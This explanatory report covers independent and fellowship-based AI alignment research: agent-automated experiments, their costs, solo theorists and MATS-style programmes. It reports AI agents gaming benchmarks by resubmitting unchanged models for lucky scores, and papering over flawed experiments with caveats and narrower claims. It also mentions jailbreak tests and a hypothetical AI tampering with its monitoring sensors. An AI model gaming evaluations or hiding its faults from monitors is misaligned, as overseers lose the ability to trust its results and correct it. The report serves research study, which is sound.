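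For each failure, the researchers scored methods on three to five benchmarks by measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

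For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours per idea. Each person had published on at least one of the ten. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

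The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers submitted a written plan and never saw how it performed, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat it as a direct comparison. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title omits "reliably".

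Another of their experiments is closer to how a person would normally work alone with an agent, giving it an idea and letting it iterate. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's opening idea gave the agents no measurable advantage on these problems. In a further test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), five agents with five different human ideas began with a wider range of methods, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. Wen and colleagues had found the opposite in April, when agents with distinct starting directions improved faster and ended higher. The two studies used different problems, and all the agents in the August study began with a shared survey of the literature, which may already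 have contained much of what the human researchers knew.

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap. It closed 2 per cent on one of the two other benchmarks and made the model worse on the other. A beginner who picked one popular benchmark would have seen an excellent result and had no reason to doubt it.

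Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. A forum user who allowed Claude 20 submissions on an image task found that the last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues had another model read every log to find such cases, and a solo researcher would need to do something similar.

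### Problems without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark to improve on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on this kind of work. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked the original authors to review what the agents produced. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become inaccurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time.

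The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own first attempts, but they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

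The agents went wrong early. The agent working on personality traits had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on one after five. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. Instead of starting again with the 110 hours it had left, it wrote a paper concluding that no detector of this kind could exist. One reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

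The agents could get criticism throughout. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the human experts' later objections, including the reliance on hand-picked examples. The serious objections, however, were mixed in with dozens of trivial ones. The experiments needed redesigning, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

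Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and some of the team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. The results will also become outdated quickly. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had gone noticeably worse, and the team planned to test newer models.

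The original authors could tell that these papers were bad, but Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases where nobody can. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear test of success, and that agents' work on these could contain systematic errors that both people and other agents miss. They are writing about a whole programme of automated research, but a person working alone is more exposed to the same problem because they have no colleague to check the work.

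### What agent runs cost

The studies put very different prices on an agent's work.

| Project | Agents and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 9 agents, 800 hours between them | About $18,000, chips included |
| One alignment failure | 5 agents, up to 240 hours between them | Up to $960 for the model, plus about 75 chip-hours of training |
| One conference paper, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 agent with helpers, 6 days | Less than half of $3,000 for the model, plus chips |
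| The detector paper again, GPT-5.6 Sol | Several agents, just over 2 days | $3,000 for the model, plus chips |

The second row is an estimate based on Chen and colleagues' figures of about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the model and about 150 half-hour training runs. It leaves out the cost of scoring the methods and monitoring the agents. The researchers paid their human participants $150 an hour, so a proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200, about as much as an entire agent run.

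In the six-month study of a 32-billion-parameter model budgeted earlier, one agent running through every working day would take 1,040 hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost $4,160 and add less than a tenth to the total of $47,520. Five agents running day and night for the same six months would cost about $87,000, more than twice the researcher's living costs. The choice of model and setup affects the cost just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol used its budget at roughly $60 an hour, and at that rate even the single daytime agent would cost more than $60,000.

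Some solo researchers avoid the question of what each run costs by paying a flat subscription. The one who worked on sparse coding did not know what his runs would have cost at the metered price, but he suspected it was little because Claude spent most of its time waiting for the chip.

### Whether agents revive solo work

On the optimistic view, agents make independent empirical work cheap again. One person with a subscription and a rented chip can now do what recently took a small team. The tools are also public. Chen and colleagues released their agent software and benchmarks, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released an agent that trains safety failures out of a model with little human help.

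The opposing view is that agents favour people who already have good judgement and large token budgets (tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for models). The argument about money is weak for small studies, as the $4,160 shows, but stronger for ambitious ones. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, which somebody living on savings could not do often. The public tools came at least partly out of Anthropic's fellowship, where the researchers had the company's backing. Money also cannot always buy the best agent. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the frontier AI research abilities of Fable 5, the version open to them.

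How much a researcher's judgement matters depends on the kind of problem. On scored problems, an expert's starting idea made no difference in the August experiment, so a beginner who used sound benchmarks might do about as well. On open questions, the agents did not notice at hour five that they were settling too soon, but an experienced researcher watching the run probably would have. None of these studies compared beginners and experts using the same agents, so the size of the difference is unknown.

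For beginners, the evidence supports using agents to get a first experiment working, preferably on a question with several established benchmarks, or by repeating a published result so that they know roughly what to expect. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, goes further in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, telling newcomers to leave all the coding in a 30-hour project to agents and spend the time on research taste. That is sensible for 30 hours, and BlueDot accepts that there is a time for writing one's own code, but leaving all the coding to agents is riskier over six months alone. People develop taste by finding out which of their choices were wrong, and an agent can turn a poor choice into a finished paper without anyone pointing it out. An agent could have written rmoehn's code in Kagoshima, but it would have been a poor substitute for the mentor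 he wanted.

An experienced independent researcher has more to gain. Someone who can already recognise a bad experiment can now run good ones without an engineer, and can try ideas that would once have taken a month each. The difficulty is choosing what to work on. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that people can take on vaguer and riskier ones, and point out that a lab could run thousands of agents at once. An independent researcher who spends six months improving a benchmark score is therefore doing work a lab can do in a weekend. The vaguer problems are a better use of that person's time, although agents are much less help with them.

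## Where solo conceptual research continues

Some people still work on the vaguest problems in alignment, outside the labs and mostly without running experiments. Many of them work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents. They ask, for example, what it means for a physical system to have a goal, or whether a machine that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals. MIRI used to be the main employer for such work, but it turned from research to public advocacy in 2024. The remaining theorists work in very small groups, or on their own with collaborators they meet at workshops and online.

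### A theorist on donations

Abram Demski, who used to work at MIRI, works much as independent researchers did in 2019. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and he chooses what to work on. He studies whether an agent can trust its later versions. An AI that can modify itself might end up with different goals, and Demski looks for the conditions under which its goals would survive. His *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes two papers on this. In the 2024 paper, he treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the 2025 paper, he let every action carry some chance, by the agent's estimate, of disrupting its thinking, which he considers an incremental improvement.

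Demski wrote both papers for ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He spends much of the year working with other people. In spring 2025 he took on four mentees at AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers join a more experienced person's project. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of the first paper, and the weekly meetings continued afterwards, open to anyone who asked. In November he attended Inkhaven, a residency whose participants publish a blog post every day for a month. He wrote up ideas he had been meaning to write about for some time, and found it exhausting. He also signed up to mentor at MATS in summer 2026.

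He still lacks the support staff an organisation would give him. He recorded the project meetings so that strangers could learn his agenda from the videos, but he disliked listening to himself and found even reviewing other people's edits difficult. By January 2026 he had put two of the videos online. He also had to raise his own income for 2027 through Manifund, a website where people publicly ask donors for money. Manifund had nudged him to report on what he did with his earlier funding, whereas the LTFF's volunteers did not routinely ask grantees for such reports in 2019.

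### Small groups and their backers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed Alex Altair's work under his own name, as "Altair agent foundations". In September 2025 the public tally of safety organisations listed his group, Dovetail Research, with five full-time staff.

Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers humans as well as AI systems and defines what it takes for two such agents to be aligned. Arb Research counted three people working on this agenda in 2025. The agenda's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes private donations, and two British government bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute. The work continues, and LessWrong's index of posts on *Agent foundations* includes an April 2026 paper by Kosoy on predicting sequences.

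Byrnes, whom the LTFF once turned down, now has funding from the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. He is trying to work out which brain circuits produce people's social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into an AI. Arb Research named nobody else working on that agenda.

Donors have reason to fund such work as insurance against bad scenarios they find plausible, even if they doubt that any one project will succeed. PIBBSS is a small organisation that brings people from other disciplines into alignment. A donor who gave it $25,000 explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that some of the "blue sky" research it supports is unlikely to succeed, but might be critical if the situation turns out worse than the donor expects. This could happen if early AI systems are no good at alignment research.

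### Wentworth after his guide

Wentworth has pursued the same question since before his 2021 guide to working independently. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explained it using the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it is increasing, but when the sugar is decreasing it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say that it gathers information and makes decisions, but their models are equations for how quantities of chemicals change. Nobody has a general way to recover the goals from the equations.

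His other example was a financial market. Certain theorems seem to imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system through a series of trades, the system must behave as though it were maximising a single measure of value. Markets are very hard to exploit in this way, but no single measure describes them. The prices at which a market will trade depend on which of its traders have become rich, so two markets holding identical shares can accept different trades. Wentworth found that the theorems assume this kind of history doesn't matter. He concluded that theorists should study real agents and correct the mathematics where it fails to fit them.

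John Wentworth's research centres on natural abstraction, the idea that the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will arrive at the same ones. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates this with gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, and soon the only facts that help predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends only on the gas. If other concepts are natural in the same way, an AI will probably form many of the ones people use. Researchers could then find a suitable concept inside the AI and direct its problem-solving abilities towards it, a step Wentworth calls "Retarget the Search".

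His main result so far concerns what he calls natural latents, which are quantities that meet two conditions. First, an observer must be able to work out the quantity from any of many separate parts of a system, just as any sizeable portion of the gas has roughly the same temperature. Second, once the observer knows the quantity, studying one part must give no further information about the others. Such a quantity captures all the information that travels any distance through the system. The result helps identify which variables a high-level description needs, but is much less help in finding the laws that connect them. It does not explain, for instance, why pressure rises with temperature.

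Wentworth spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. By the end of 2025 he was looking for what he called the next foothold, and did not yet know what it would look like. One approach is to keep studying physical systems, and the other is to train neural networks on real-world data, such as images, and look for patterns in how they store what they learn. If powerful AI arrives soon, he expects to hand some research to AI systems, but he thinks human understanding would still limit progress, because someone has to tell real results from slop.

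John Wentworth, who wrote the best-known guide to independent alignment research, no longer works alone. At the end of 2024 he estimated that working with his colleague David Lorell had made him about three times as productive, and that the pair needed another three- to fourfold improvement to be roughly on track. They are still independent in his broader sense, since they choose their own problems.

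### Why theorists want to stay outside

The simplest argument for funding solo conceptual research is that it costs little more than the theorist's living expenses. Another is that few people do it. One participant in the forum debates about theory agreed that experimental research was valuable, but thought an extra person would add more by working on theory, where there were fewer people. They also thought the prospects for alignment were poor without major progress on the foundations, however many experiments people ran.

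Wentworth's own argument is about incentives. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagined two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each enter the field through a fellowship or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting a model's knowledge even when its visible reports might be false. After a few months she understands the difficulty well, sees no way forward and moves into governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets some small, tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. Wentworth compared this to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

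He thought the labs made this worse. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will tend to adopt whichever of two theories of the danger lets the company continue. *What just happened?* makes a related charge, that research presented as safety work helped the three leading companies advance their capabilities. A theorist with no employer can start by assuming that the companies' whole approach is mistaken.

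People who reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* a year or so later accepted some of its argument. One agreed that labs have incentives to believe alignment is easy, but thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible choice of problems on which progress was possible. The reviewer read most of the essay as a complaint that other researchers did not share Wentworth's taste for physics. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised, also thought the essay dismissed mainstream work unfairly. He still believed that mathematical research was neglected and possibly crucial, but expected it to produce results only through contact with ordinary engineering.

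Researchers without an employer still depend on funders. In Wentworth's story, funders keep Bob going and eventually drop Alice if she persists. A theorist escapes this pressure only by finding donors who will accept years with little to show, as PIBBSS's donor was prepared to do.

Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with more technical skill. He thought making headway on the hardest problems took roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though his own formal education ended with an undergraduate degree. The postdoc level is a higher bar than he set in his 2021 guide. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaced years of technical study. He also wanted the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He now thinks most beginners are not ready to work alone on theory, which matters to any beginner who cites him in favour of doing so.

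### Who can tell whether it is working

Wentworth gets less direct feedback than an experimenter, who usually finds out when a method fails. He checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as gases and circuits. These checks can show that a theory misdescribes those systems, but not that a correct theory will help anyone align an AI. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell tried to test the theory's usefulness by building an image editor. They tried to adjust the natural latents inside an existing image-generating network, hoping the edits would match users' own concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well. Wentworth was more troubled by how little the failure had taught them, and he called the project a major mistake.

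Readers also struggle to judge how much progress this research makes. In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one argued that Wentworth was making little progress relative to how close he had said he was. The reader thought he was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and lumping together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another agreed, and guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. The first reader thought that number was far too high if it meant work of Wentworth's quality, and ranked his philosophical work on alignment third, behind that of Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI's founder) and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The second then said Wentworth was very likely in the top ten for publicly demonstrated understanding of alignment. Neither could point to a result that would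 settle how much he had achieved.

The first reader also admitted to not having followed the research in detail since summer 2024. This is a common difficulty with theory, because judging it properly takes long study and few people who are able to do it have the time. An isolated theorist may get many opinions but hardly any checking. Adam Shai, who works on the theory of neural networks at the small research group Simplex, has warned fellow critics of the mainstream that it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas. He thinks they should show what they can do with those ideas in an experiment or a working model.

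Some doubt that theory is the right tool. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, questioned Paul Christiano's attempt to explain neural networks through mathematical arguments. It argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, hacks and intuition, and predicted that progress in alignment would come the same way. Wentworth replies to this kind of objection that engineering works well mainly where solid theory already exists, because trial and error is too slow until theory has narrowed the options.

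Deep learning is an awkward case for Wentworth because it advanced a long way without much theory. But its engineers could see when a model got better, whereas some of the failures that worry theorists would be hard to see. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth pointed to an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it. Its overseers might see nothing wrong and so have no errors to learn from. Theory matters less if dangerous systems first show their faults in small, visible ways that experimenters can correct. If they conceal their faults, somebody needs to understand such systems beforehand. That is a good reason to do theory, but it doesn't give theorists better feedback on their own work. Demski gets slightly better feedback from working with co-authors, and Wentworth from a partnership with Lorell, but both arrangements mean no longer working entirely alone.

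### Fewer theorists, or only a smaller share

Theory's share of the field has clearly fallen. The public tally of safety organisations allows a rough comparison, if each organisation's listed headcount is taken as constant for every year it existed. In 2019, 12 of about 134 technical staff (9 per cent) were at groups working on agent foundations or similar theory, with ten at MIRI and two at Kosoy's group, CORAL. In 2025 the total was again 12, but that was only 2 per cent of technical staff. They were spread over CORAL, Dovetail, a one-person group called Orthogonal and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

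The two twelves match partly by luck. Most of the organisations have probably grown since 2019, so the total of 134 is likely too high for that year, and MIRI may have had more than ten researchers then. Arb Research's estimates for 2025 are even less precise. Its figures for eight of its nine theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 full-time staff, and some people, including Demski, appear under more than one agenda. It gave no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations itself.

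A count of publications would not settle the question either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers papers and blog posts but leaves out private documents and chat servers, where theorists often develop ideas before publishing them. It is impossible to tell from this evidence whether more or fewer people do conceptual alignment research than in 2019. The largest salaried team no longer exists, and several smaller ones have appeared. The number of people working without any organisation is the hardest to establish, and the tally includes neither Demski nor Wentworth.

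## How fellowships and extension phases replaced solo apprenticeship

In summer 2026, a newcomer who wanted to learn Demski's kind of theory could apply to work with him for 12 weeks at MATS. In 2019, the same person would have studied alone, posted on the forums and hoped for a reply from somebody like Demski. Fellowships now offer this sort of apprenticeship in most branches of alignment research, although they turn most applicants away and their mentors have a large say in what fellows work on. MATS is the best documented of these fellowships. Most of its projects are no longer theoretical, and it has also dropped theory from its name, which now stands for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security", according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

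### Getting in

For the cohort starting on 19 January 2027, MATS took applications from 18 August to 6 September 2026 and planned to send offers in November. Applicants fill in a general form and choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical or Theory. Those who pass apply to streams, which are groups of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Depending on the stream, they may also have to complete a coding test, a work trial or an interview. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, and MATS combines the rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a test explicitly allows it.

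MATS expects the general form to take one or two hours, but the later stages can take much longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on an earlier round without receiving an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. By comparison, Wentworth had needed about a day to apply for a grant. yeedrag still recommended putting effort into the general form, because applicants can reuse the answers for other fellowships that ask similar questions.

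The most detailed figures on the odds of admission come from an unsigned set of analyses that appears to use MATS's own records for summer 2026. One of them, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, reports that 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed an initial screen. Of these, 804 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent of applicants.

MATS used language models for much of the early marking. On the Empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, research skills made up half of the combined score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The research skills score counted in full only if the applicant's experience closely matched the streams they wanted, and was multiplied by 0.85 for experience in an adjacent field and by 0.6 for a distant one. Somebody with perfect marks and distant experience would therefore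 have scored 80 out of 100. Wentworth had advised newcomers to bring in knowledge that others in the field lacked, but on this track a background in a distant field lowered their score.

It is hard to tell how well MATS selects fellows. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that in three cohorts, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Information from the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Part of the reason is that mentors rated only the people they had admitted, and a test cannot separate people who all did well on it. In winter 2023–24, 40 per cent of those admitted had perfect coding scores, compared with 15 per cent of all applicants. But the average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, while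 MATS was changing its selection methods. The line between the last person admitted and the first one rejected is probably somewhat arbitrary.

Knowing someone still helps applicants get in. The analyst found that the strongest references came from people at AI safety organisations, much as Habryka had relied on referrals from people he trusted.

Fellowships have also become harder to get into. MATS accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, or 63 fellows. By summer 2026 it had five times as many applicants and twice as many places. The organisers had said earlier that mentors' time was the main limit on the number of fellows, and that they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". Almost all of the winter 2023–24 mentors said that an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects.

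### Twelve weeks with a mentor and a manager

MATS fellows work full time for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS pays them $1,600 a week and covers travel, housing, an office, and weekday lunches and dinners. The pay comes to $40 an hour, the same rate as in summer 2023. A survey after that summer found that former fellows would, on average, have come for $13.50 an hour, and 35 per cent would have come for nothing. MATS cut the rate to $30 the following winter and used the savings to fund about 18 more fellows. The organisers acknowledged that their survey could not reach anyone who had stayed away because of the pay.

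Fellows do not always get the mentor they most wanted. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted offers for summer 2026. Sixty-one per cent joined one of their top three streams, including 37 per cent who joined their first choice. Another 22 per cent joined their fourth choice or lower. The other 18 people joined a stream they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list.

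MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week, and 38 per cent of fellows said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme. Some fellows got much less from it. One remote fellow told MATS that meetings in the last few weeks lasted 20 to 30 minutes and were mostly progress reports. This fellow had done most of the project alone, with help from people other than the mentor.

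Research managers make up for some of this. MATS first tried them in London in autumn 2023, with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow every week to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent him a weekly report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins with the fellows. Before this, MATS had offered optional coaching sessions, and the coaches rarely spoke to mentors.

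MATS extended the system to the whole winter 2023–24 cohort. The median fellow estimated that it had helped them get 10 per cent more done and valued it at $1,000, while the median mentor valued it at $3,000. These are participants' own estimates, collected by the organisation that provided the service. One fellow realised while talking to the manager that work was slow because of lack of sleep. A weekly conversation with somebody who can spot a problem and tell the mentor is close to what rmoehn said he had needed in 2016.

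Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, runs a stream that includes more teaching than most. In late 2023 he took 30 people into a month-long remote course before he chose his fellows. They watched him do research live, read papers together and wrote code in pairs. They then did a two-week research project, also in pairs, and he chose ten people mainly on the results. Some people took part without pay because MATS was short of money, and others asked to follow the course with no chance of a place.

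Halfway through the 12-week MATS program, fellows submit a research plan. In winter 2023–24, they had to explain which danger from AI motivated the project, how the research would reduce it and what they would do next. Ten former fellows graded the plans. At the end of the program, each fellow gave a ten-minute talk to the cohort and local researchers, who scored it. By January 2026, a poster session had replaced the talks (MATS, 2026). In 2019, nobody would have looked at an LTFF grantee's work after three months unless the grantee arranged it.

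### How the extension grew

Twelve weeks is seldom enough to finish a study, and by 2023 MATS was already running a funded extension, where Perez tried out research managers. The next well-documented extension ran from 1 April to 19 July 2024. Of the 63 winter fellows, 50 applied and MATS accepted 36. Just over half worked from a shared office in London, a few from Berkeley and the rest remotely.

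In deciding which of these fellows to pay to stay, MATS considered their mentors' endorsements, the marks for their research plans and whether they had already won outside money, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The organisers valued outside money partly because it meant that another organisation had assessed the research. An LTFF grantmaker came to explain how the fund made decisions, and many fellows reused parts of their research plans in their applications to it. In early 2024, many people still paid for their next few months of research with small individual grants, but they now applied with a written plan and the support of a mentor and a programme. Fellows reported that finding mentors and collaborators became less of an obstacle over the course of the programme, but funding became more of one.

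MATS now arranges funding for extensions itself. For the winter 2027 cohort, it offers extensions of 6 to 12 months with a stipend of $7,680 a month, continued mentorship and compute. It also covers housing, so a six-month extension costs MATS much more than the $46,000 it pays in stipends. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work from the first 12 weeks without knowing who did it. About 80 per cent of fellows who apply for an extension get one.

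In January 2026, MATS estimated that about 75 per cent of all fellows went on to the extension, compared with 57 per cent in 2024, and that the extension made up about 60 per cent of the total time fellows spent at MATS. These figures imply that a fellow who continues stays for about six more months. The first 12 weeks now serve partly as a trial for the extension.

The initial fellowship solves a vetting problem that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) never solved. The fund's volunteers rarely had time to properly evaluate applicants they didn't know, whereas a fellow applying for an extension has already worked with a mentor and a research manager for three months.

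The extension also spares fellows the gaps between grants that rmoehn had to save for. MATS usually starts it about two weeks after the main programme finishes and provides an office and colleagues. An individual grant, however, lets a researcher work on a question that no available mentor would endorse, and start without first competing with 2,000 other people for a place.

### Other fellowships

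AI companies and research centres now run their own fellowships. The three compared below all last longer than MATS's first phase. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's terms, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. The weekly pay is 2.4 times MATS's, although MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. One month of the compute allowance would cover all six months of the study of a 32-billion-parameter model budgeted earlier.

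Astra is a programme at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. It already existed in winter 2023–24, when one MATS fellow named it as the likely alternative to MATS. vivekstills's *Programs Directory* describes it as fully funded, in person and open to both empirical and theoretical work. OpenAI also places its fellows at Constellation but lets them work remotely.

| Programme | Dates | Length | Mentors |
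|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere |
| Anthropic Fellows | Cohorts starting in May and July 2026 | 4 months | Anthropic researchers |
| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027 | About 6 months | Senior researchers |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Nearly 5 months | OpenAI researchers |

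According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, Anthropic first planned a six-month fellowship for 10 to 15 people, but the programme has since changed. MATS paid $15,000 for its 12-week summer 2026 programme, as it announced at the time, and will pay $19,200 for the 12-week winter 2027 programme. It has also added an autumn cohort, so there are now three a year.

Shorter programmes still exist. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience. The company programmes are narrower because all the mentors work for one employer. OpenAI lists safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents among its priorities, and particularly wants "empirically grounded" work. Somebody who shares Wentworth's view that the companies' whole approach is mistaken would have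 little reason to apply there. MATS leaves more room for disagreement because it draws mentors from many organisations, including small theory groups such as the Alignment Research Center.

### Low acceptance rates and thousands of fellows

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, late April 2026) collected the published material on hiring and training in the field. Zurek reported that many technical fellowships accepted under 3 per cent of applicants, but she expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a fellowship in 2026. The acceptance figure came from her own research, which she said was coming soon but does not appear to have published by early October. She had been involved in AI safety for only four months and warned that much of her evidence came from a few organisations, mainly MATS. The figure is plausible given MATS's own acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent, but nobody outside her project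 can yet check which programmes it covers.

Both numbers can be right, because acceptance rates count applications and the same people apply to many programmes. Someone who applies to ten fellowships that each accept 3 per cent of applicants has a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer, if the decisions are independent. In practice programmes look for similar things, so a strong applicant's chances are higher and a weak one's are lower. The total also probably includes larger, less selective programmes. MATS would account for about 360 of the fellows if it filled three cohorts at its summer size.

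Even the lower estimate is more than three times the number of technical staff in the September 2025 public tally of safety organisations. The fellows can't all get jobs at existing safety organisations unless those organisations grow very quickly. Fellowships can therefore be very hard to get into and still produce more graduates than the field can readily supervise or hire.

Zurek was more worried about applicants who do not get in. She thought reviewers with thousands of applications had little time for each and would reject promising candidates for fairly random reasons. She also noted that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

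### How much the fellowships replaced

The winter 2023–24 cohort provides the best evidence on whether fellowships took people away from solo work. When the programme began, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter without it. Twenty-four per cent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent chose independent research with one. A further question of overlap affects these shares and the 21 per cent who said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment and the 13 per cent who said they would have been taking classes, because MATS's descriptions conflict on whether fellows could choose more than one answer.

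On these figures, about 15 of the 63 fellows had given up solo research to join. One of them expected to have done similar research "more independently and with less mentorship". Most fellows would not have worked independently, so the programme mainly brought in people from jobs and universities. The answers are limited evidence because fellows gave them after MATS had accepted them, and some who expected to work alone might not have found funding. The survey covers one winter in one programme, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the much larger cohorts of 2026.

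MATS did not set out to end independent research either. In 2024 it listed independent research as one of the paths it prepared fellows for, alongside joining existing organisations and founding new ones. For a while it probably increased the number of well-qualified people applying to the LTFF for grants. It replaced those grants more fully once it began paying for the extension phase itself.

Fellowships have largely replaced the solo apprenticeship, in which people taught themselves alignment research with the help of forum comments and small grants. That path served many of them poorly, but it let them choose their own research questions, which fellowships often do not.

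Fellows' freedom to choose their research varies by stream. According to MATS's pages for its autumn 2026 programme, mentors in the cybersecurity and scheming streams set the direction, though the cybersecurity mentors let fellows decide on tactics. Fellows in the Anthropic stream may pitch their own projects alongside the researchers' and get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude" to define a project with the mentor's agreement, but warns them not to expect help with debugging code. In the summer 2026 programme, Demski planned to discuss his research with each fellow and agree on a topic by the second week. He wanted people with both philosophical and mathematical skill, and thought that someone with plenty of one but almost none of the other would probably struggle.

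Fellows also choose a stream before they choose a project. By the time Demski discusses topics with them, they have already decided that it is worth studying when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and he has decided that they are suited to that work. Wentworth had wanted newcomers to look for a way of framing the problem that nobody else was using. That is hard to do in a stream, because the mentor provides the framing.

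Deadlines also discourage open-ended thinking. In a forum discussion of MATS's standards, one mentor recalled spending most of a 2017 internship sitting and thinking about AI safety, with only a few blog posts to show for it. He thought it had made him think more deeply afterwards. Fellows now have good reason to avoid spending a fellowship this way, even when their mentors would welcome it, because a project that others can easily judge does more for their careers. The mentor said he had looked for people who would be happy just to think when choosing his latest group. An applicant with no technical background replied that such mentors were very hard to find.

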